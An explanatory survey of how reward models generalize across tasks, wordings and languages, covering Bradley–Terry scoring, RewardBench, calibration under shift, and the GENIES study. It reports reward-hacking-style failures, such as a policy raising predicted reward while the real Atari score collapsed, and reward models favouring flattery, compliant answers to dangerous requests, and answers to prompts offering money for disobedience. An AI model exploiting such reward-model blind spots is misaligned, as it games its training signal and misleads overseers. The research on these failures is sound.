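# How reward models generalize beyond their training data: tasks, domains and languages

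## What reward models are and what it means to use them outside their training data

A reward model is a language model trained to score answers. It takes a prompt (a question or a task) and a response, and returns a number that should be higher for responses people would like better. Developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but a person can usually say which of two answers is better. Training on such comparisons lets the model score any answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses these scores to train chatbots, helped produce ChatGPT and Claude.

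The training comparisons cover only certain questions, certain ways of writing and one standard of quality. Developers then use the reward model to score other material, such as code, medical advice, answers in Korean or the output of a chatbot that did not exist when the annotators made the comparisons. The accuracy of those scores depends partly on how the reward model is built.

### From comparisons to scores

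To build a scalar reward model, developers usually start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Its last layer converts an internal state into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers replace that layer with a linear layer, which outputs a single number by computing a weighted sum with learned weights (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, *RewardBench*, 2024).

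Its training data are preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt, a response that a judge marked as better (the chosen one) and a response that the judge marked as worse (the rejected one). The judge may be a person or another language model. To get from choices to scores, developers borrow a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

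P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The margin, A's score minus B's, is 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a judge prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's actual choice. Here it is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

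Statisticians normally apply the Bradley–Terry model to contestants who meet often. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots. The Arena had 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million votes, enough to rate each chatbot from its own results. In a preference dataset, a response is typically compared with only one other response, once. N responses then yield N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons. This is too little data to score each response from its own comparisons, so the network has to compute scores from features of the text, using the same weights for every response.

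This is why a reward model can score a response that nobody has compared with another, and why that score can be wrong. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. But their guarantee is an average over pairs like those in the training data, so it doesn't cover other kinds of pairs.

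A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. Given a prompt and responses, it writes a judgment, often after some reasoning. To train another model on that judgment, developers still need a number. A common method, which *RRC* (2026) uses as its main baseline, is to take the probability that the model assigns to the token naming the preferred response. Another is to ask the model for a rating from 1 to 10. When Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RewardBench 2*, several candidates often received the same rating.

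### Three uses and a free constant

In RLHF, the policy is the language model being trained. It answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. In best-of-N selection, the developer samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. In filtering, the developer scores every item in a dataset and discards those below a threshold.

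Researchers partly improvise the reward thresholds they use to filter data. *LLMSR@XLLM25* (2025), a paper on training a model for structured reasoning, kept synthetic examples with a reward above zero. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a paper on a judging model, used an off-the-shelf reward model to clean four datasets and chose a separate threshold for each by experiment. The Bradley–Terry formula justifies separate thresholds better than a fixed threshold of zero.

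Training on preference pairs determines the differences between scores for the same prompt, but not their overall level. Adding 5 to both scores in the example above gives 6.2 and 5.2, but the margin is still 1.0, so the prediction is still 73% and the loss is the same. More generally, adding any function c(prompt) to r(prompt, response) leaves all comparisons between responses to the same prompt unchanged. It therefore doesn't affect pairwise accuracy, which is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, or which response wins a best-of-N draw. It can, however, change which responses pass a filter with a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 1.0, the original scores keep A and drop B, while the shifted scores keep both.

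Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested six open reward models on HelpSteer, a set of responses that annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each model, they set a score threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. The same threshold kept 26 to 35% of the other half. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset of the same type, it kept 46 to 60% for five of the six models. Some of that rise may reflect better responses, since the two datasets differ in who wrote the responses and who rated them. Either way, a developer who reused the threshold on HelpSteer2 with any of those five models would have kept well over the intended 30%.

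However, the levels do carry information about which prompts have better answers. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled all of HelpSteer's validation prompts and kept the top 30% of responses by raw score, the selected responses had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated on separate responses, made the selection worse for all six models. For the three trained only on pairs, the average rating fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points, even though their loss leaves the levels free. The levels are presumably informative because one network scores every prompt, so what it learns about good text within prompts also affects comparisons between them, though nothing in the training objective guarantees this.

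The margin between two scores can be converted into a probability, and one can check whether that probability is calibrated, meaning that pairs with a predicted 73% go the predicted way in 73% of cases. Because of the free constant, a single score of 1.2 can't be converted into a probability, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a further calibration step before using such a score as a measure of confidence.

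### What can differ from the training data

Data is out of distribution for a reward model when the prompts, the responses or the standard for judging them are unlike those in its training data. A prompt shift changes what is asked. For example, a reward model trained on everyday chat might have to score solutions to programming problems. A response shift changes how the answers are written. For example, a newer chatbot may answer the same questions at greater length and with more headings than any response in the training pairs.

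In a criterion shift, what counts as the better answer changes. *RewardBench* shows this with UltraRM-13b, a reward model trained mainly for helpfulness. On requests for dangerous content, where the benchmark counts a refusal as correct, the model scored the refusal higher only 18% of the time. On harmless requests that contain alarming words, where helping is correct, it was right 95% of the time. Random guessing would give 50% on both, so a result as low as 18% suggests that the model consistently preferred answers that comply, even when the benchmark counted refusal as correct.

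Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) expected this problem when they set out the research programme behind much of this work. Their paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, lists the distribution of feedback as one of five main challenges. They wrote that machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like their training data, but a reward model has to be right about behaviour the policy has not tried. Otherwise it can't steer the policy towards good behaviour or away from bad behaviour. They thought the problem was more severe for the reward model than for the policy, because developers can sometimes repair a policy by training it further if the reward model is intact.

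Training alone can&also cause a response shift, because the policy's answers change as it learns. Leike and colleagues reproduced an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The predicted reward kept rising while the real game score collapsed. They suggested continuing to collect feedback during training to remedy this. They knew of no principled solution for inputs far from the training data, and proposed handing such cases to a person or widening the training data.

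A reward model can do poorly in a new domain because its base model lacks the necessary ability, even if the preference it learned transfers. For example, it may misjudge Thai answers because its base model handles Thai poorly. More English preference pairs would not fix that, but a base model with better Thai might. Malik and colleagues made the two causes easier to tell apart by training reward models from several base models on two collections of preference pairs, the Tulu mix and the Skywork mix. They tested whether each reward model could pick the one right answer among four. In mathematics, the base model mattered most. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small model that is strong in mathematics, was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for one trained on the same pairs but built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is ten times larger. The choice of pairs made no consistent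 difference in mathematics, but it made a large difference on a test of whether an answer addresses the question asked. On that test, the same base model scored 71.3% after training on Tulu pairs and 93.7% after training on Skywork pairs, so it had the necessary ability but the Tulu pairs did not fully bring it out.

A reward model may fail in a new domain because its base model lacks the ability to judge responses there. A direct check is to train a second reward model, from the same base, on preference pairs from that domain. If the second model does well, lack of ability did not cause the first model's failure. Few studies do this extra training, so many reported failures of transfer could be failures of ability.

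### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Much of the evidence on reward models comes from two benchmarks made largely by the same group at the Allen Institute for AI. *RewardBench* pairs each prompt with one right and one wrong response and reports pairwise accuracy, so random guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* pairs most prompts with one right and three wrong responses, so random guessing scores 25% on those.

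| Benchmark | Category | Prompts | What separates right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat | 358 | A thorough answer against a weaker one |
| | Chat Hard | 456 | Subtle differences, including fluent answers to the wrong question |
| | Safety | 740 | Refusing harmful requests, helping with harmless ones that look harmful |
| | Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics against faulty versions |
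| RewardBench 2 | Factuality | 475 | An accurate answer against answers with errors |
| | Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeying a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| | Math | 183 | A correct solution against incorrect ones |
| | Safety | 450 | Declining a request that the model should not fulfil |
| | Focus | 495 | Answering the question asked against answering an altered one |
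| | Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers against incorrect ones |

For *RewardBench*, Lambert and colleagues chose pairs in which one response is preferred for a verifiable reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the other. Older test sets record annotators' preferences, and because annotators disagree, accuracy on them levels off at 60 to 70%. *RewardBench* includes four of these sets as a fifth category at half weight. Starling-RM-34B, one of the larger reward models of its day, reached 92% on the Chat Hard pairs drawn from an ordinary chat benchmark, but only 31% on pairs in which the rejected response is a good answer to a related but different question.

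Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts for *RewardBench 2* from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. *RewardBench* had reused prompts from public tests, which may have leaked into training data. The Ties category in *RewardBench 2* has its own scoring for requests with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow," which has seven. A reward model gets full credit only if every right answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the right answers. Models score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* than on *RewardBench*, partly because beating three wrong answers is harder than beating one.

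In 2024 it was still an open question, as Lambert and colleagues acknowledged, whether such scores predict usefulness. The first answer came from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which found that among the top models, higher *RewardBench* scores were associated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues then tested best-of-N and training separately. For best-of-N, they used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, to generate 16 responses to each prompt in seven public tests, and had each of 113 reward models pick one. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated with the quality of their picks at 0.87.

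In PPO training, a reward model's benchmark score usually didn't predict how well the policy would perform. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu family and had Tulu prompts in their training data. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but their policies all finished between 59.5 and 60.7, with no visible advantage for the higher scorers. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17, at 72.9, came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and its policy finished at 54.5, barely above where it began. Two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork pairs produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5. A lower benchmark score clearly meant a worse policy only among very poor reward models, which they had trained on deliberately reversed preferences.

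Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should share its lineage with the policy and its training prompts with the RLHF run. The result is odd because the Llama-based reward model that scored 72.9 was also the best of the 17 at best-of-N, on responses from the same model that PPO started from. It could rank that model's ordinary output well, so the harm seems to come from something that training adds. The policy could be moving towards answers that the reward model misjudges, or the reward model's scores could be too large or too small for the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues reran the Llama-based models with a weaker penalty, which is slight evidence against the second explanation, but three reward models and one policy are too few to decide between the two.

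## Unfamiliar prompts compared with unfamiliar responses

A reward model has to score unfamiliar responses when a policy's answers to familiar prompts change as it learns, and unfamiliar prompts when a chatbot's users ask new kinds of questions. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) changes prompts and responses separately to see which change harms a reward model's performance more.

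LeVine and colleagues tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with under half a billion weights. The reward model's training data included people's choices between two summaries of the same text. The test used pairs of this type, with the text as the prompt and the summaries as the responses. They machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish or German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

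They measured accuracy and calibration. The confidence for a pair is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the higher-scoring response, so it lies between 50% and 100%. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted pairs into ten bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more pairs.

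| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2 points, while translating the summaries lowered it by more than 6. Accuracy was 65.5% with English prompts and French summaries, and 64.5% when both were in French, so the language mismatch doesn't explain the larger drop.

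### Overconfidence under mild shifts

If the reward model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 87% on English text, 86% with translated summaries and 81% with translated prompts. Under that assumption, translated summaries led to more mistakes but barely lowered the model's confidence, while translated prompts lowered its confidence more than its accuracy and so reduced its overconfidence, improving its calibration.

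To control the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. With a 25% chance of changing each word, "this relationship can be fixed" became "this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid". Small changes to the responses lowered accuracy faster than confidence, so calibration got worse. Translation had about the same effect as a 15% chance of changing each word. Under heavy changes, confidence fell sharply too, and calibration became better than on unchanged text.

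That recovery has little practical value. When both responses are nearly random words, the reward model has little basis for telling them apart, so it probably gives them similar scores. A margin near zero means a confidence near 50%, and accuracy is also near 50%, so the model is well calibrated but little better than a coin toss. After a mild change, the text still has features that produced large margins in training, but some of those features no longer indicate the better response. The reward model then makes more mistakes at high confidence, and a developer who discards only low-confidence judgments will miss them.

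*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models that estimate a partial solution's chance of success overestimated it, especially when a weaker language model had written the solution or when the problems came from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Harder problems are a prompt shift, so unfamiliar prompts may harm calibration in some settings, although harder problems also change the solutions.

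### The energy score

Since confidence is a poor warning sign, LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar pairs with the energy score, which they adapted from image and text classifiers. For two responses A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), it is

energy = −log(e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

A higher energy is supposed to mean a less familiar pair. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 give an energy of −1.51, while scores of −1 and −2 give 0.69. The margin is 1 and the confidence is 73% in both cases, but the second pair's higher energy suggests that it is less familiar. Calculating the energy requires only the reward model's outputs, so the method also works when developers can't see the model's weights or training data.

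They measured the energy score's success by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar pair has a higher energy than a random familiar one. Random guessing would give 50%. The energy score reached 63% for translated prompts, 73% for translated summaries and 77% when both were translated. Even in the best of these cases, a threshold that correctly classified 95% of one group misclassified 60% of the other.

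One reason to expect modest results from the energy score is that a classifier's outputs rise when an input resembles its training examples, whereas a reward model's score is supposed to rise when an answer is good. Two poor answers of a familiar kind will therefore have high energy, just as unfamiliar answers do. The energy score also depends on the overall level of the reward scores, which the pairwise loss does not constrain.

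All these results come from one small reward model and one task. LeVine and colleagues don't claim that random word changes resemble any real shift. They also note that the original preference may no longer hold once most of a summary is nonsense, so the accuracy figures for heavy word changes can't show how well the reward model judged those summaries.

### Why the prompt matters so little

LeVine and colleagues found that even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected. This is partly because anything the prompt adds equally to the two responses' scores cancels out in the difference between them.

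*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested an open reward model on identical responses to prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. Scores averaged about 0.24 higher when the detail was white or male. This constant shift cancels out when comparing responses to the same prompt. But responses also scored higher with the prompt that had produced them than with the altered one, and that difference can change which response scores higher.

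The prompt can also matter little because the margin between two responses barely depends on it. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took response pairs from the training data of the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B and replaced each prompt with random others from the same dataset. The margins stayed centred on their original values. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which a given pair of responses typically appears with only one prompt. The model can then reduce its loss by learning only which response looks better regardless of the prompt.

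They split the margin into a prompt-free gap, which depends only on the two responses, and a prompt-related gap, which is the rest. The prompt-free gap is the number d that satisfies

average over prompts x of sigmoid(margin(x) − d) = 1/2.

Subtracting d leaves the reward model with no preference between the two responses on average over prompts. Mao and colleagues derive this rule from information theory. They require the prompt-related preferences to share no information with the prompt-free ones. Among the splits that meet this condition, they choose the one whose prompt-related preferences have the highest entropy, a measure of information. The average preference falls steadily as d rises, so a binary search finds d without training a second model.

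Suppose response A is a detailed explanation and B is a single sentence. A's margin over B is 3 under a prompt that asks for detail and 1 under a prompt that asks for one sentence. If the two prompts are equally likely, d is 2, because sigmoid(3 − 2) and sigmoid(1 − 2) average to 1/2. The prompt-related gaps are then +1 and −1. The request for one sentence correctly shifts the margin toward B by 1, but the general gap of 2 in A's favor is larger, so the reward model still scores A higher when B is the right answer.

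Mao and colleagues show that the simpler method of comparing each response's average score over prompts can mislead. Suppose response A scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while response B scores 0 on those prompts and 1 on the rest. A's average is 1,000 and B's is about 1, yet B scores higher on 99.9% of prompts. Their rule gives a d of about −1, which favours B.

The split depends on the weights assumed for the prompts. The average should weight each prompt by how likely it is to have produced the two responses, but that likelihood is unknown for most public datasets. Mao and colleagues instead give the true prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among randomly drawn prompts. If the true prompt had all the weight, the whole margin would count as prompt-free.

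They used the split to choose training examples. At each step, their method updates the reward model on pairs where the prompt-free gap between the chosen and rejected responses is small or negative, and returns the others for later use. They tested it on two deliberately flawed versions of SHP, a public preference dataset, and on 300,000 ordinary pairs. In the first flawed version, the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. For the second, they copied half the pairs, switched which response was preferred in the copies, and justified the switch by adding a request for the longest or shortest possible answer to the prompt.

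| Training data | Base model | Ordinary training | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, mostly longer responses chosen | Llama 3.2 1B | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| SHP with swapped copies | Llama 3.2 1B | 46.4% | 51.6% |
| 300,000 ordinary pairs | Llama 3 8B | 72% | 82% |
| 300,000 ordinary pairs | Mistral 7B | 66% | 75% |

The figures are average accuracies on *RewardBench*. Ordinary training on SHP without the swapped copies gave 52.0%, so the method recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost to those copies. On the ordinary pairs, it also beat RRM, which reached 77% and 70%. RRM is an earlier method that adds mismatched prompts and responses to the training data.

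These gains don't all come from closer attention to the prompt. In the test with mostly longer responses, accuracy rose only from 29.8% to 31.1% on the Chat Hard pairs, which include fluent answers to the wrong question. Even with a weaker preference for length, this small model was still not good at checking whether a response answers the question.

Larger reward models do take some account of the prompt, but often not enough to pick the response that fits it best. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built 1,097 sets of four responses to the same question in different styles. For each response, they had a language model write a prompt that made that response the best of the four, such as a request for a precise legal definition or for an explanation to teenagers. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four the same way every time, so it would get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons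 right and pick the best response 25% of the time. The best of the 24 models they tested got 70% of the comparisons right and picked the best response 49% of the time.

### Changes of wording and changes of domain

LeVine and colleagues left open whether larger reward models are as sensitive to unfamiliar responses. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion weights and tested them separately on changes in wording and changes in domain.

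They also compared two ways of computing a score. What they call an explicit reward model is the usual scalar kind. An implicit reward model does without the added linear layer. Its score is

β · log(probability of the response after training / probability before training),

where β is a fixed positive number. Direct preference optimization, a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, relies on this score. Both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss.

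Razin and colleagues calculated how one training step changes the score of a new response, assuming the internal states stay fixed. An explicit model's score rises if the new response's internal state is more closely aligned with the chosen response's state than with the rejected one's. These states largely encode meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should also gain. An implicit model's score also depends on the exact tokens. Making some words more likely makes the words that could have replaced them less likely, so the score of a paraphrase can fall.

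The first test used short replies that agreed or disagreed with a statement. After training on replies such as "A truthful reply is yes", explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly", the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit models were right only 2% of the time.

For a more realistic test, they trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a chat dataset, or on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions. GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the UltraFeedback test responses but not the prompts.

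| Training pairs | Test pairs | Change | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | None | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Paraphrased responses | Wording | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| | French responses | Wording | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| | Spanish responses | Wording | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| | RewardBench code | Domain | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| | RewardBench mathematics | Domain | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| | RewardMATH | Domain | 59.4% | 59.3% |
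| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | None | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | RewardBench mathematics | Wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | RewardBench code | Domain | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| | UltraFeedback | Domain | 48.7% | 47.5% |

Translating only the responses lowered the explicit models' scores by 9 to 11 points, somewhat more than in LeVine and colleagues' experiment. Paraphrasing within English lowered scores by 6.5 points, so much of the sensitivity to responses may have little to do with knowledge of a language. Later studies ran larger tests on translated data.

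Part of these losses may come from the rewriting. A translation program or GPT-4.1 puts both responses into its own style, which can erase some of the difference that made one of them better. Translating a prompt leaves that difference intact, so the comparison may overstate how much harder unfamiliar responses are for reward models than unfamiliar prompts. Razin and colleagues checked 40 paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept their meaning, but neither team reports asking people to judge again which response was better after the rewriting.

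The chat results support the theory about implicit models less clearly than the results on short replies do. Explicit models led by about 11 points on both the original test pairs and paraphrases, but by only 3 to 5 points on translations. Razin and colleagues argue that ordinary test pairs already differ from the training pairs in wording, which would explain the lead on the original pairs. The mathematics results are clearer. Both kinds of model scored 97% on RewardMATH, but on differently worded solutions from RewardBench, the implicit models scored 51.5%, close to guessing, while the explicit ones scored 98.8%.

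The ranking was different when the models were tested on a new domain. Implicit models did better than explicit ones on code, whether they were trained on chat or mathematics. After chat training, implicit models also did better on RewardBench mathematics, but the two kinds tied on RewardMATH. After mathematics training, neither kind did better than guessing on chat. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit models did better in some of these tests.

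## Sixty-nine changes of task, difficulty and context

Razin and colleagues tested too few changes of domain to show a pattern. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested 69 changes between training and test data. They wanted to know whether reward models could one day judge work that people can't check, such as advanced research. Nobody can measure accuracy on such work directly, so they instead measured how well reward models carry over between tasks that people can check.

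Each change has a source dataset of about 650 pairs for training and a target dataset for testing. The main reward model started from LLaMA-30B, which Meta released in 2023 without training it to follow instructions. Developers now start from much stronger models and use tens of thousands of pairs or more, so the accuracies are mainly of historical interest.

The changes are of two types. "Extreme" changes make the target very different from the source but are not designed to expose any particular mistake. "Probing" changes test for a specific wrong rule, using target pairs on which that rule gives the wrong answer.

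| Type | Category | Example of source and target |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Skill | Python programming, then US history |
| | Response quality | Poor answers to general requests, then good ones |
| | Difficulty | Easy visual pattern puzzles, then hard ones |
| | Similarity to internet text | Ordinary Python, then Python with altered syntax |
| | Encoding | General instructions, then answers in Spanish |
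| | Context | Mathematics questions, then a fictional character doing mathematics |
| Probing | Unwanted personas | General instructions, then prompts that offer money for disobeying |
| | Spurious cues | Pairs in which the better answer is shorter, then pairs in which it is longer |

ChatGPT wrote at least part of most datasets. An undergraduate checked samples from seven of the datasets and agreed with 94% of the labels overall, but with only 61% for a dataset of Reddit comments, where the comment with more votes is labeled as better.

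### Measuring what training brings out

To separate failed transfer from a lack of ability in the base model, Clymer and colleagues define elicitation as

elicitation = S / T,

where S is the accuracy on the target after training on the source, and T is the accuracy on the target after training on the target itself. For T, they use the best of seven training methods.

After training on Python problems, LLaMA-30B chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Its elicitation, which is this accuracy divided by the ceiling T, was 87%, so T was about 0.84 / 0.87, or 97%. The transfer is less impressive than 87% suggests, because tossing a coin would give an elicitation of 50 / 97, or 52%.

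Differential elicitation subtracts what the language model could do before any preference training:

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T.

Z is the accuracy of a zero-shot baseline, which picks the response with lower perplexity, meaning the one whose tokens are more likely on average under the language model, given the prompt. Clymer and colleagues' other results imply that this baseline was right on roughly two thirds of the history pairs. The differential elicitation would then be about (84 − 67) / 97, or 18%, so the training on code accounts for only a small part of the 87%.

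The ceiling is imperfect because training on the target can teach a new skill. LLaMA-7B, a smaller model, reached 99% on hard puzzles about ordering objects by density after training on them. Low elicitation on those puzzles might mean that the model lacked the skill before that training, rather than that its preferences failed to transfer.

### Where the wrong rules show

Elicitation was high for several other extreme changes, including 96% from ordinary Python to Python with altered syntax and 75% from easy to hard pattern puzzles. These results could suggest that the reward model had learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction. Clymer and colleagues therefore took reward models trained on the same kinds of source and tested them on probing targets.

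| Training pairs | Test pairs | Zero-shot | After training | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 41% | 59% | 94% |
| Code | Science questions that request a wrong answer | 18% | 42% | 95% |
| US history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 14% | 12% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Problems with a tempting wrong answer | 37% | 13% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Prompts that invite flattery | 52% | 94% | 97% |
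| Mathematics | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 48% | 46% | 92% |

The ceilings show that LLaMA-30B could learn to make nearly all these judgments from suitable examples. Without them, it often did worse than guessing.

The requests for a wrong answer are a criterion shift, because an accurate answer now breaks the instruction. The reward model trained on code scored slightly below chance on them. The one trained on a mixture of general instructions and exam questions did much worse. Its published differential elicitation implies an accuracy of about 10%, so it chose the accurate answer about nine times out of ten. In the training pairs, the accurate answer was normally also the one that followed the instruction, so the pairs did not distinguish preferring accurate answers from preferring answers that follow instructions.

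The evidence is weaker for prompts that mention a reward for disobeying. One simplified prompt asks for an animal that barks and forbids an answer in capitals, "even though if you did you would receive $100". Clymer and colleagues report that models trained on general instructions preferred blatantly disobedient answers to such prompts. Judging by their figures, this happened on about half of the pairs, and on 54% after training on mathematics. Both rates are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

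The reward models might also have overlooked the instruction even if no money had been offered. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting the problem statement barely changed the scores reward models gave to solutions. Testing the same prompts with and without the offer would show whether the money matters.

Training on the pattern puzzles nearly eliminated the preference for flattery, raising accuracy on the flattery test to 94%, compared with about 42% after training on general instructions. Perhaps puzzles with one correct solution give a model less reason to associate agreeable answers with good ones. But the same type of training lowered accuracy from 37% to 13% on problems with a tempting wrong answer, so it did not improve the model's judgment in general.

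### Do reward models favour likely text?

Clymer and colleagues noticed that the trained reward model tended to fail where the zero-shot baseline failed. Across the 69 changes, the two models' accuracies correlated at 0.7. The trained model chose the same response as the baseline on 70% of the test pairs but the right response on only 66%, so it was better at predicting which response LLaMA gave a higher probability than at choosing the right one.

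This is surprising because a reward model has no built-in preference for likely text. Its new final layer starts with random weights, and swapping the labels in training would reverse its preferences. A lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern either, because the ceilings were close to 100% for most targets and had almost no correlation with accuracy after training on the source.

One explanation is that training rewards a shortcut, which is to choose the more predictable response. A bad answer can go wrong in many ways, so it is often less predictable than a good one. On the source data, choosing the lower-perplexity response was correct 78% of the time for extreme changes and 67% for probing ones. A reward model could learn that rule and keep applying it to the target data.

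If reward models learn to favour likely text as a shortcut, they should share more of the baseline's mistakes when that rule worked better on their training data. Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relationship, with a correlation of 0.2. They also trained models on datasets in which the more likely response was usually wrong. If the shortcut explanation were right, these models should favour unlikely text and correlate negatively with the baseline. The correlation disappeared but did not turn negative. This test is not decisive, because many of those datasets were narrow and repeated the same words in the preferred answers, so the models could have learned those words instead.

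Clymer and colleagues suggest that LLaMA may respond to features that are common in its pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, rather than to likelihood itself. They call their evidence for this weak. Malik and colleagues provide some support from newer reward models, which ranked eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked text from their own base model or its relatives slightly higher than other reward models did, even when both had trained on the same preference data.

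Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found a similar influence on values. They had reward models score one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those built on Gemma, Google's open model family, favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The base models' word probabilities differed in the same way.

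When Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models on the same 77,000 pairs, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. They needed about 100,000 pairs to largely remove it, far more than the 650 in GENIES. But some inherited preferences may disappear more easily. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) examined preferences triggered by short added prefixes. It found that base models differed before training, but the reward models built on them became similar.

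### Larger models and other training methods

Clymer and colleagues compared models with 3, 7, 13 and 30 billion weights. Accuracy on extreme changes rose with model size, and faster than the zero-shot baseline's did. Average accuracy on probing changes did not improve. Larger reward models also shared more of their mistakes with the baseline. A small model's results were still useful for predicting a large one's, since the accuracies of the 7-billion and 30-billion models correlated at 0.90 across the 69 changes. This range of sizes is too narrow to support many conclusions about current models.

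To compare training methods, they selected 15 varied changes on which standard fine-tuning did poorly. These form the GENIES benchmark. The standard method was LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones fixed. The best of the seven methods was mass mean shift, which looks for a direction in the model's internal activations that separates good from bad responses. It works as follows:

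1. Record the outputs of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, at the end of each training response.
2. Keep the 48 heads whose outputs best separate good responses from bad ones.
3. Subtract the average output for bad responses from the average for good ones.
4. For a new pair, choose the response whose activations lie further in that direction.

| Method | GENIES benchmark | All extreme changes | All probing changes |
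|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Mass mean shift | 12 | 7 | 14 |
| Random guessing | −1 | −24 | 8 |

The figures are average differential elicitation, in points. A method that reached the ceiling on every benchmark change would score 48. The two methods tied on extreme changes, and standard fine-tuning was barely better than guessing on probing changes.

The benchmark exaggerates the advantage of mass mean shift, partly because Clymer and colleagues chose changes that were hard for standard fine-tuning. Much of the advantage also comes from a single change, in which the better answer was always the shorter one in the source and always the longer one in the target. On this change, standard fine-tuning gained 0 points over the baseline, mass mean shift gained 63 and random guessing gained 52. Guessing can gain that much only if the baseline was almost always wrong, so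 standard fine-tuning must have been too. Mass mean shift stopped the model from applying the length rule, but was only modestly better than guessing. On the other 14 changes, mass mean shift averaged 11 points and standard fine-tuning averaged 9.

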